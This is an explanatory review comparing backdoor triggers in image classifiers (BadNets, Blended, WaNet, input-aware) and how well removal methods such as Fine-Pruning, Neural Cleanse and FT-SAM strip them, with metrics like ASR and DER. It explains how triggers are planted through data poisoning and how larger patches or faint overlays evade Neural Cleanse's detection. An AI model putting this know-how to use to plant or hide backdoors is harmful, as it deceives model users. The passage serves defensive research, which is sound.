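# How trigger design affects the removal of backdoors from trained models: BadNets, Blended, WaNet and input-aware attacks

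## Backdoors, their removal after training, and how success is measured

A backdoor in an image classifier is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model and that appears only when an input carries a particular change, the trigger. The classifier works as its owner expects on ordinary pictures, but assigns any picture with the trigger to a class that the attacker chose, the target class. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the standard example, a traffic-sign recogniser that handles ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed-limit sign when a stop sign has a yellow Post-it note on it.

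The risk arises because many people who use a model did not train it, or trained it on data they could not check. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used model weights from third parties. Someone who receives such a model can try to remove a backdoor, usually without knowing whether the model has one or what the trigger looks like. Researchers have proposed many removal methods, and their results vary a great deal with the trigger. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest method, a further round of training on clean pictures, against ten attacks on the same network. The extra training cut the share of triggered images that the model assigned to the target class from 98.9% to 1.3% when the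 trigger was a slight warping of the picture, but only from 97.7% to 82.2% when it was a second image blended faintly over the first.

### How an attacker plants a backdoor

For example, a small neural network can learn to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and ship. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, and the collection has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions on the training pictures mostly match their labels.

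Suppose an attacker picks "airplane" as the target class and a white square of 3×3 pixels in the bottom left corner as the trigger. The attacker paints the square on 5,000 of the 50,000 training pictures and changes their labels to "airplane". The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, is then 10%. The altered pictures show cats, ships and frogs, and have only the white square in common. The network can easily fit their labels by linking the square to "airplane", while it learns the ordinary task from the other 45,000 pictures. After training, it classifies a picture of a cat correctly unless the white square is in the corner, in which case it classifies the picture as an airplane.

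Gu and colleagues explain how a single network can both classify pictures and detect a trigger. An attacker free to choose the architecture would build a separate network for each task and add a final layer to merge their outputs. The user normally fixes the architecture, so the attacker trains the given network on poisoned data to find weights that imitate this arrangement. Gu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, using one bright pixel as the trigger and every possible pair of source and target digits. The backdoor raised the error on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points compared with a network trained on clean data. On digits with the trigger, the network failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A buyer who tests the model on held-out pictures therefore sees nothing wrong, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

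Papers differ in how they choose the target class and how they calculate the poisoning rate. In most experiments the trigger sends every class to one target, while in an "all-to-all" attack it sends each class to the next in the list. A poisoning rate of "10%" can also mean slightly different things in different papers. In the example, the attacker replaces 5,000 of the 50,000 pictures, which gives 10%. Gu and colleagues instead added triggered copies to the full training set, so 5,000 copies would make up about 9% of 55,000 pictures. Dunnett and colleagues define the rate as the ratio of triggered to clean examples, which is about 11% for 5,000 triggered and 45,000 clean pictures.

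### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, divides attackers by what they control. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker can change only the training data, and someone else chooses and trains the network. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) studies a particularly weak attacker of this kind, such as an insider on a data-collection team, who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set and can add only a few examples. Adding around 50 poisoned pictures to a face-recognition system's training set of about 600,000 gave an attack success rate above 90%.

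In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and hands over the finished model. The attacker can therefore adjust the trigger and the weights together, or add training objectives that make the backdoor harder to find. Both attacks by Nguyen and Tran in this comparison assume such an attacker. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a second network alongside the classifier to generate a new trigger for each image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp as the trigger and also trains the classifier on images with other warps and their correct labels, so that only the chosen warp activates the backdoor.

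Benchmarks class BadNets as data poisoning because the patch normally works with altered data alone, which is how later experimenters run the attack. But Gu and colleagues had outsourced training in mind, where a dishonest contractor may also change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand, and they had to adjust the training settings for some of their digit attacks.

Post-training removal is for defenders who get a model only after it has been trained. In these experiments, the defender has full access to the model's weights and a small set of clean pictures, but does not have the poisoned training data, any triggered pictures, or the name of the target class. Benchmarks often set the clean data at 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 pictures for CIFAR-10. Dunnett and colleagues also tested defenders with much less data: 100, 10 or 2 pictures per class, the last of which gives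 only 20 pictures for a ten-class model. Other defences work at different stages, for example by filtering the training data or by rejecting suspicious inputs once the model is in use.

### How triggers differ

Wu and colleagues sort triggers along four axes. A trigger is either visible or invisible to a person. It is local if it occupies a small patch and global if it covers the whole image. It is additive if the attacker combines a pattern with the image, and non-additive if the attacker changes the image in some other way. It is fixed if every image gets the same pattern, and input-specific if the pixel changes differ from image to image.

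A formula from Nguyen and Tran's work on input-aware triggers makes the third axis more concrete. Write x for the clean picture, p for a pattern of the same size, and m for a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The triggered picture is

x̂ = x · (1 − m) + p · m,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. In the running example m is 1 on the nine pixels of the white square and 0 elsewhere, so the square simply overwrites what was there. If m instead has the same low value everywhere, the formula gives a faint overlay, as in the attack known as Blended. Input-aware triggers use the formula too, but p changes with x. A warp does not fit it, because there is no pattern p to add: the attacker moves the picture's own pixels.

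The table places four attacks on these axes, with the labels that Wu and colleagues give them.

| Attack | Change to the picture | Attacker | Visibility | Coverage | Combination | Across pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Overwrites a small patch | Data-poisoning | Visible | Local | Additive | Fixed |
| Blended | Lays a faint second image over the first | Data-poisoning | Invisible | Global | Additive | Fixed |
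| WaNet | Bends the picture slightly | Training-controlled | Invisible | Global | Non-additive | Input-specific (one fixed warp) |
| Input-aware | Inserts a pattern generated for that picture | Training-controlled | Visible | Local | Additive | Input-specific |

The enlarged edition of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists WaNet as both sample-specific and "static", and Input-aware as sample-specific and "dynamic". WaNet is static because its attacker picks one warping field at the start and uses it for every picture. For each position in the image, the field fixes the nearby point from which the new colour comes. These displacements never change, but their effect depends on the picture. A shift of half a pixel alters almost nothing in a patch of clear sky, where neighbouring colours are nearly alike, but it can alter a pixel a good deal along the edge of a wing. A white square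 leaves nine identical pixels in every triggered picture, whereas a warp leaves no pixel values in common. A defender who looks for one pattern of pixels to paste onto every image will therefore not find WaNet's trigger in that form, even though a single rule generates it.

Other labels can be disputed. Dunnett and colleagues describe BadNets and Input-aware as replacement triggers, since they overwrite pixels, and put warping in its own category. They list WaNet as dynamic, whereas the 2024 benchmark lists it as static. They also qualify the label "local" for Input-aware, because its patterns vary in position and scale and can affect the whole image. Nguyen and Tran justify WaNet partly by arguing that people easily spot blended images, which is hard to reconcile with the label "invisible" for Blended.

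In the table, both input-specific triggers come from attackers who control training, while both fixed triggers come from attackers who do not. If a removal method works on BadNets and fails on Input-aware, the cause may be the changing pattern or the attacker's control of training. Comparing these four attacks cannot show which. Attacks outside the table can help, such as SSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each picture but is run in the benchmarks as plain data poisoning, without control of training.

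### Four families of removal method

Each family of removal methods relies on an assumption about backdoors, and a trigger that violates this assumption can make the backdoor harder for those methods to remove.

Fine-tuning continues to train the model on the defender's clean pictures. It relies on clean data alone to shift the weights far enough for the backdoor to fade. Variants such as Zhu and colleagues' FT-SAM change the training procedure to force larger shifts.

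Pruning removes the neurons or channels (filters that a layer applies across the picture) that seem to carry the backdoor. It assumes that the backdoor sits in a few components that the defender can identify. Fine-pruning (FP) removes channels with low activation on clean pictures, while adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) removes neurons that disrupt the model's predictions unusually strongly when perturbed.

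For each class, trigger inversion searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all clean images to that class. It then uses the results to repair the model. The best-known method of this kind, Neural Cleanse (NC), assumes that one pattern works on every image and that this pattern is noticeably smaller for the target class than for the others.

Adversarial unlearning finds slight changes to the input that mislead the model and trains the model to resist them, usually over many rounds. It assumes that these changes resemble the real trigger closely enough that a model trained to resist them will also resist the trigger. The defender must also limit the size of the changes, and Dunnett and colleagues point out that this limit is itself a guess about the trigger. Methods include i-BAU, which finds one change for all pictures, and SAU, which finds a separate change for each.

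The families overlap in practice. Fine-pruning ends with a round of fine-tuning, and a defender who has recovered a trigger by inversion still has to retrain or prune the model to remove the backdoor.

### The measures

Experimenters report two basic numbers before and after applying a removal method. Clean accuracy is the share of clean test pictures that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. In the running example, the experimenter paints the white square on each of the 9,000 test pictures that are not airplanes and counts how many the model classifies as "airplane".

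The ASR excludes real airplanes because correct predictions on them would inflate it. A model with no backdoor and 93% accuracy would label about 930 of the 1,000 airplanes "airplane", and counting those would put its ASR above 9%. Even with airplanes excluded, its ASR would not be zero, because it mistakes a few birds and ships for airplanes. If its 7% of errors fell evenly on the nine wrong classes, its ASR would be about 0.8%, so an ASR of 1% after removal is about as low as one can expect for such a model.

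A method can always lower the ASR by wrecking the model, so the two numbers need reading together. Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER) to combine them:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

Here ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate and ΔACC the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. Suppose a method brings the ASR of the running example from 99% to 4% and its clean accuracy from 93% to 91%. Then

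DER = (0.95 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.965.

DER runs from 0 to 1. It is 1 when a defence cuts the ASR from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy, and 0 when accuracy falls from 100% to zero and the backdoor stays. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, which is easy to misread as half a success. Published tables often give DER as a percentage, so a row of 50.00s means that the method did nothing useful.

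Zhu and colleagues justify the two max terms in the defence effectiveness rating (DER) by saying that a defence rarely raises clean accuracy or attack success rate (ASR). When a defence does raise either one, the increase doesn't affect the DER. In their CIFAR-10 results, Neural Cleanse raised the ASR of a model with an Input-aware backdoor from 98.35% to 98.98%, but the DER was still 50.00.

The formula also weighs a point of accuracy the same as a point of ASR. Against BadNets, Neural Cleanse cut the ASR from 93.79% to 0.90%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.82% to 57.22%. Few people would want a classifier that gets more than 40% of clean images wrong, yet the formula gives this result 0.79. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.57 against Blended, where the model kept nearly all its accuracy and most of its backdoor.

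The highest possible DER also depends on how well the attack worked before the defence. If the ASR starts at A, the DER cannot exceed (1 + A)/2. The all-to-all version of BadNets in the same experiments started at 74.42%, which caps the DER at 0.872. FT-SAM reached 0.867 there and 0.985 on Input-aware, although it left an ASR of about 1% in both cases. Differences of this size between attacks therefore do not show which backdoor was harder to remove.

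Of these numbers, a real defender can measure only clean accuracy. Researchers can compute the ASR because they planted the trigger themselves, but a defender has no triggered pictures. The defender can therefore tune a method's settings only by watching clean accuracy, which doesn't show whether the backdoor is going away. Dunnett and colleagues give this as one reason why methods that depend on careful tuning are risky in practice.

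### Why a low attack success rate is not recovery

ASR counts only the mistake of assigning a triggered picture to the attacker's target class. When the model no longer classifies a triggered cat as "airplane", it may classify it correctly as "cat" or wrongly as "frog". Recovery accuracy, which some papers call robust accuracy, distinguishes these cases by measuring the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to their true class. When measured on the same pictures, ASR and recovery accuracy add up to at most 1, and the remainder is the share assigned to another wrong class.

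Take the running example again, with two imaginary defences that both reduce the ASR to 4% and leave clean accuracy at 91%.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 4% | 4% |
| Clean accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Recovery accuracy | 88% | 55% |
| Triggered pictures given another wrong class | 8% | 41% |
| DER | 0.965 | 0.965 |

Defence A has nearly restored the model. After defence B, the white square no longer makes the classifier answer "airplane", but the classifier still puts 3,690 of the 9,000 triggered pictures in some other wrong class. The attacker can no longer choose the answer but can still make it wrong. A sign recogniser in this state would no longer read a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit, but it would often fail to read it as a stop sign. Both defences have the same DER because the formula does not include recovery accuracy.

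Two groups have proposed measures that do take it into account. The 2024 edition of BackdoorBench has a robust improvement rate (RIR), which has the same form as DER but puts the rise in recovery accuracy in place of the fall in ASR:

RIR = [max(0, rise in recovery accuracy) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2

If recovery accuracy stood at 1% before the defence, A scores 0.925 and B scores 0.76. Dunnett and colleagues prefer to divide by the clean accuracy that the model had before the defence. Their recovery difference ratio (RDR) is

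RDR = (clean accuracy before − recovery accuracy after) / clean accuracy before,

so that zero is ideal. It comes to 0.05 for A and 0.41 for B. A companion figure, the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR), puts clean accuracy after the defence in place of recovery accuracy, and is 0.02 for both.

The division matters when comparing datasets. Wu and colleagues plotted recovery accuracy against ASR for every pair of attack and defence. On CIFAR-10, most points lay close to the line where the two add up to 1, so pictures no longer assigned to the target class were usually assigned to their true class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 100 and 200 classes, most points fell well below the line. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, since a model with more classes has more ways to be wrong. Part of the shortfall, however, comes from low accuracy on clean pictures. Their network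 classified only 57% of clean Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, so even a flawless removal would leave roughly 43% of triggered pictures with a wrong label. RDR corrects for this, and with most of the leading methods it still got worse from CIFAR-10 to GTSRB, which has 43 traffic-sign classes, and again from GTSRB to Tiny ImageNet. Recovery is therefore harder on larger tasks, but by less than the raw plots suggest.

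People who design removal methods rarely test for recovery. Dunnett and colleagues surveyed 18 methods, and only SAU's designers had done so. The designers of the others judged success by ASR and clean accuracy, which would not have revealed a result like defence B's. Even a high recovery accuracy covers only the trigger used in the test, and does not show whether a dormant backdoor remains in the weights.

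## BadNets: a small fixed patch

BadNets uses the simplest kind of trigger, a few opaque pixels in a fixed place. Researchers designed the first removal methods with patches like this in mind, and BadNets is still a standard test. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that they tested BadNets and Blended most often. Some methods remove BadNets almost completely, but others, including recent ones, leave it nearly intact, even though many researchers regard it as an easy case.

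### The attack and why networks learn it quickly

The attack needs little more than pasted patches, changed labels and ordinary training. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues tested both the single pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They placed these triggers in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original digit, so that no clean digit could set off the backdoor. In the all-to-all version, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of triggered digits, and its error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data. Poisoning 10% of the training set was enough for the attack to work, and higher rates made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean digits.

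Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 photographs of American signs and three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs with these respective stickers as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

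A patch is easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned picture. To recognise airplanes, by contrast, a network has to find features that hold across different angles, backgrounds and lighting. Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of pictures. In a batch of 128, about 13 pictures carry the white square from the running example, and all 13 push the weights towards the same link between square and label. The square is also about the size of the window that a single convolutional filter examines, so the network needs very few filters to detect it. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that only recognised the trigger.

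Some defences that work during training exploit this speed. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes one called Anti-Backdoor Learning, which sets aside the examples that the network fits suspiciously early and later trains the network to unlearn them.

The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer, probably because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. Instead, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when a sticker was present. These neurons survived when Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers and retrained the rest of the network on Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the sticker, compared with 72.7% and 70.2%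 for a network without the backdoor.

### Fine-Pruning: removing channels that clean pictures do not use

Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean pictures, so a defender can look for them without knowing the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a removal method on this idea in *Fine-Pruning*. Dolan-Gavitt and Garg had also helped design BadNets. Later attackers have tried to train backdoored models without such neurons.

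The defender runs clean pictures through the network and records the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active, and measures clean accuracy after each removal. The first channels removed respond to nothing, so removing them has no effect. The next channels respond to the trigger but not to clean pictures, so removing them lowers the attack success rate. The defender stops when clean accuracy falls too, because the removals have reached channels the network uses to classify clean pictures.

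After pruning, fine-tuning repairs the damage. Fine-tuning alone can fail to remove a BadNets backdoor because these networks use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. If a neuron's output is zero on every clean picture, a small change to its weights doesn't affect the error, so training leaves those weights as they are.

Liu and colleagues tested fine-pruning on three backdoors: sunglasses in a face-recognition system, a noise pattern in a speech-recognition system, and the BadNets sticker on traffic signs. Their sticker attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. Fine-tuning alone lowered its success rate from 99.1% to 92.1%, while fine-pruning lowered it to 28.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.3%. Fine-pruning reduced the success rates of the two targeted attacks to 0% for faces and 2% for speech.

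The 28.8% looks worse than it is. Liu and colleagues defined success in the untargeted attack as

1 − (accuracy on signs with the sticker) / (accuracy on clean signs),

so the figure measures how well the network recovers, and not just whether the attacker still controls the answer. It implies that the repaired network read roughly 60% of the signs with stickers correctly. A sticker also makes a sign harder to read for a network with no backdoor. The honestly trained network in Gu and colleagues' experiment got 90.0% of clean signs right and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square, which this formula would count as an attack success rate of about 9%. Fine-pruning therefore removed most of the backdoor's effect on the signs but not all of it.

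An attacker who controls training can defeat the pruning stage. Liu and colleagues built such an attack by removing the silent neurons, training the backdoor into the rest, and then putting the silent ones back as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face-recognition system, the backdoor kept working until clean accuracy had dropped below 23%. But because the backdoor shared its neurons with the ordinary task, fine-tuning on clean pictures could change them. It reduced the attack's success rate on faces to zero. Fine-tuning and pruning thus make up for each other's weaknesses, at least on these networks.

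### Neural Cleanse: searching for the patch

Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), looks for backdoors by measuring, for each class, how large an overlay is needed to make the model assign images from other classes to it. Normally, the overlay has to cover much of a picture before the model classifies cats, ships and trucks all as frogs, but a small patch is enough if frog is the target class of a backdoor.

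1. For a class t, the defender searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

   ℓ(t, f(x · (1 − m) + p · m)) + λ|m|

   over a set of clean pictures x. The expression inside f is the formula for a triggered picture from the previous section. The function f is the model, ℓ measures how far its output is from class t, and |m| is the sum of all the values in the mask. The weight λ controls how heavily the search penalises a large mask. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures ended up in class t.

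2. The defender repeats the search for every class, which gives one mask size per class.

3. The defender finds the median size and each class's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation (MAD). Each class then gets an anomaly index:

   anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

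In the running example, the mask of the 3×3 white square adds up to 9 out of a possible 1,024, or less than 1%. A search that works well should find a mask for "airplane" no larger than about 9, because the attacker's own patch already does the job. Suppose that the other nine classes need masks of 96, 104, 110, 118, 122, 127, 135, 141 and 152. The median of all ten sizes is 120 and the MAD is 15.5. The index for "airplane" is then

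(120 − 9) / (1.4826 × 15.5) ≈ 4.8,

far above the threshold. The next smallest mask, at 96, has an index of only 1.0.

Wang and colleagues tested BadNets on a digit classifier, a traffic-sign classifier and two face-recognition models. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the picture, and they poisoned 10% to 20% of the training data. Their detection method gave all four backdoored models an anomaly index above 3 and all the matching clean models an index below 2. On one of the face models, it wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 classes along with the real target.

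The recovered patches were close to the originals but not identical. On the traffic signs, which are also 32×32 pixels, the real patch was 4×4, a mask size of 16, and the search found a mask of size 14.71 in the same place. On the larger face pictures, it found a mask of 171 for a patch of 576. According to Wang and colleagues, such gaps arise because the network may not learn the exact shape and colour of the patch, and because the search drops pixels that the backdoor doesn't need.

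#### Repairing the model

A defender can use a recovered patch in two ways. The first is pruning, in which the defender compares activations with and without the patch and removes the neurons whose activations differ most, until the patch stops working. On the traffic-sign model, removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer brought the attack success rate close to zero but lowered clean accuracy by 5 percentage points. It is surprising that so many neurons had to be removed, because the top 1% were enough to activate the backdoor on their own. Wang and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since weaker neurons can still carry the signal after the strongest are gone. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. It cut attack success below 1% on all four models and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 percentage points.

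The second way is unlearning, in which the defender pastes the recovered patch onto some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. Wang and colleagues usually took 10% of the original training data, added the patch to a fifth of that sample and trained for one pass. They also ran the same training without the patch, which shows how much of the effect came from the extra training alone.

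| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning with the recovered patch | After training on clean pictures only | Clean accuracy before and after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% | 98.54% → 97.69% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% | 96.51% → 92.91% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% | 97.50% → 97.90% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% | 95.69% → 97.38% |

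Clean pictures alone barely weakened the backdoor, so nearly all of the reduction came from using the recovered patch. Finding the trigger is therefore the main step in removing a BadNets backdoor.

Neural Cleanse can still detect BadNets. Abad and colleagues ran it and two newer detectors on sets of ten poisoned models, and the detectors found successful BadNets attacks in several architectures. Neural Cleanse is less dependable for repairing models. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zhu and colleagues, it removed the BadNets backdoor but lowered the classifier's clean accuracy by more than a third.

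### Larger, moved and fainter patches

The calculation for the 3×3 patch also shows how an attacker might escape detection by using a larger patch, since Neural Cleanse looks for a mask that is much smaller than the rest. With the sizes in the example, an 8×8 patch has a mask of 64 and an index of 2.4, so the method would still flag it. A 9×9 patch has a mask of 81 and an index of 1.7, which is below the threshold, although the patch covers only 8% of the picture.

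Real limits can be higher, because the search often recovers less than the full patch. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on their traffic signs in steps from 4×4 to 16×16, and detection failed once the square grew beyond 14×14, about 19% of the picture. The limit also depends on the task. The method could find patches covering up to 18% of the picture on digits and up to 39% on the face model, which has 1,283 classes. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of classes. A model with more classes tends to need larger masks for the classes without a backdoor, so a large patch still stands out.

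Moving the patch to another fixed position changes little, because the search can place its mask anywhere. A patch that works in several positions is harder to remove. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign model to respond to a white square in any of nine places (the corners, the edges and the centre). One round of Neural Cleanse found and removed only one of these triggers. After three rounds, all nine had success rates below 5%. The defender has to know to repeat the procedure, because removing one trigger doesn't show whether the other eight still work.

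Making a small patch more transparent does not hide it from the mask-size test, because the search penalises the total weight of the mask, which falls as the patch fades. If the white square in the example has an opacity of 20%, its mask is 0.2 on each of nine pixels, or 1.8 in total. A person may find this faint square harder to see, but it should stand out even more in the test than the opaque one if it still works on nearly every picture. A faint patch may also be harder for the network to learn, in which case the search could need a stronger version of it to reach its 99% target.

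The trigger's colour and shape matter less. Wang and colleagues replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels on all four models, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in every one. Unlearning then cut the attack success rate to below 4.2%.

The attacker can also limit which pictures the patch affects. Neural Cleanse looks for an overlay that works on pictures from every class, but Gu and colleagues' stop-sign attack was meant to affect only stop signs, which the model would classify as speed-limit signs. Wang and colleagues suggest handling such attacks with a separate search for each pair of source and target classes. This worked on a digit model with one such backdoor, but a model with 43 classes would need 1,806 searches. The problem doesn't arise in most later BadNets experiments, because their patch sends every class to one target.

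In all these variations, the trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) points out that the search methods of the time assumed a fixed pattern and missed triggers such as a change in the style of the whole image.

### How current methods fare against BadNets

In one of the more recent comparisons, Iwahana and colleagues tested their new method against eight existing ones. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, on three datasets with a poisoning rate of 10%, and gave the defender the usual 5% of clean data. Their BadNets trigger was a small picture of a sunflower, which has more detail than a white square.

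The new method applies the idea behind Neural Cleanse to the network's internal features instead of the input pixels. For each class, it calculates the smallest shift in the features just before the final layer that would make the network assign all clean images to that class. An unusually small shift identifies the target class. The method then fine-tunes the network to classify images correctly even after this shift. The shift is meant to imitate the trigger-activated change (TAC), the change in a channel's activation when the trigger appears, without access to the trigger.

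The table gives the attack success rate of BadNets after the new method and four of the others.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.97% |
| Fine-Pruning | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.94% |
| ANP | 2.67% | 100.00% | 91.76% |
| FT-SAM | 2.78% | 100.00% | 0.23% |
| SAU | 1.29% | 0.00% | 0.54% |
| Iwahana and colleagues' method | 10.88% | 6.78% | 0.00% |

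Only SAU brought the attack success rate below 2% on all three datasets, but it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.81% to 85.84%. FT-SAM nearly eliminated the backdoor on two datasets and had no effect on the third. The new method kept CIFAR-10 accuracy at 92.03%, but it performed worst there against BadNets. It left the other five attacks in the comparison with success rates of at most 1.7%, including WaNet and Input-aware, which most people would expect to be harder to remove.

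The result for Fine-Pruning is the most striking, because Liu and colleagues designed the method with this kind of backdoor in mind. On CIFAR-10 it had no effect on the patch backdoor, but with the same settings it cut the attack success rate of WaNet from 99.59% to 0.79% and that of Input-aware from 98.81% to 0.32%. This may be partly because Iwahana and colleagues set the pruning ratio at 20%. In the original experiments, attack success fell sharply only after the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the channels in the last convolutional layer. A defender who stops at 20% may never reach the channels that respond to the patch, leaving only fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

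Liu and colleagues' account of silent neurons would then explain the difference between triggers. Fine-tuning would leave the patch's channels unchanged if clean pictures rarely activate them, but it would weaken a warp's backdoor if the warp relies on channels that also process ordinary shapes and edges. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results, and it would mean that the simplicity of BadNets can protect it. The network also matters, since Fine-Pruning reduced BadNets to 58.88% on the larger ResNet-50.

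Abad and colleagues also found that BadNets withstood compatibility clustering, a defence that tries to separate poisoned examples from clean ones before training so that the defender can discard them. On CIFAR-100, BadNets still had an average attack success rate of 93.8% after this filtering. Across all the attacks in the study, the average for the same defence ranged from 55.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 95.1% at a rate of 20%. BadNets was near the top of that range, which may partly be because networks learn its trigger easily, so the poisoned images that the filter misses leave a strong backdoor.

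Other defences did much better in the same study. NAD, which fine-tunes a model with guidance from a cleaned copy of itself, cut the success rate of simple patch and overlay triggers on CIFAR-100 to about 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes and more than a million images, NAD severely reduced clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, so better tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

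Results from a single BadNets run may also be unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of them.

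## Blended: a faint image laid over the whole picture

The Blended attack uses a fixed trigger, like BadNets, but lays it faintly over the whole picture. A defence that looks for a small patch can therefore miss it, and ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove the backdoor. Several groups have designed stronger forms of fine-tuning, but their results vary considerably between studies.

### The attack

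Chen and colleagues make a triggered picture with the formula

x′ = (1 − α)x + αt,

where x is the clean picture, t is the overlay, and the blend ratio α sets how strongly the overlay shows. At α = 0.2, a pixel with a brightness of 100 under an overlay pixel with a brightness of 250 becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 250 = 130. Chen and colleagues used two overlays, a cartoon of Hello Kitty and an image of random noise, and judged that people would overlook the noise at higher blend ratios than the cartoon.

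Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 80% by adding 115 blended pictures to a face-recognition training set. When they pasted glasses onto the faces instead, 57 pictures were enough for a rate above 90%. They used glasses because a blended overlay has to change the whole image at test time, which a person standing in front of a camera can't easily do. Blended is therefore mainly a threat where the attacker can submit an image file.

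The attacker can use a low blend ratio in the training data, where someone may inspect the pictures, and a higher one when exploiting the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that a stronger overlay at test time raises the attack success rate. Experiments on removal may not test this higher ratio. For example, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) used Hello Kitty at a ratio of 0.2 for both training and testing. A repaired model that is unaffected by the cartoon at 0.2 might still respond to it at 0.4.

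### Why a search for a small mask can miss the overlay

Neural Cleanse penalises the total weight of the mask it searches for. A blended overlay corresponds to a mask with the value α at every pixel. On a 32×32 picture with α = 0.2, the total weight is 0.2 × 1,024 ≈ 205, about the same as that of an opaque 14×14 patch. Wang and colleagues found that detection failed on traffic signs when the patch was larger than that.

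Suppose the attacker in the running example uses this overlay instead of the white square, and the nine other classes still need masks weighing 96 to 152. The overlay then weighs more than an ordinary mask, so the search may find an ordinary mask for "airplane" instead of the overlay. At α = 0.1, the overlay weighs 102 and has an anomaly index of only 0.8. With these numbers, Neural Cleanse would flag it only if α were below about 0.07 and the attack still worked at that strength. These weights are upper limits, because part of the cartoon may be enough to activate the backdoor.

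Neural Cleanse failed against Blended on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found that the attack still had a success rate of 84.3% after the defense was applied. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024), clean accuracy and attack success were exactly the same before and after the defense, which suggests that Neural Cleanse flagged no class.

On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues got the opposite result. Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate of Blended from 97.6% to 0.04% but left that of BadNets at 99.9%. The larger number of classes, which tends to make ordinary masks larger, may explain the success against Blended, but it doesn't explain the failure against BadNets, whose small patch should have been even easier to find. The mask calculation shows how an overlay can escape detection, but it doesn't predict the outcome for a particular model.

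### Why ordinary fine-tuning can leave the weights almost unchanged

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average loss on the defender's clean pictures:

minimise the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y),

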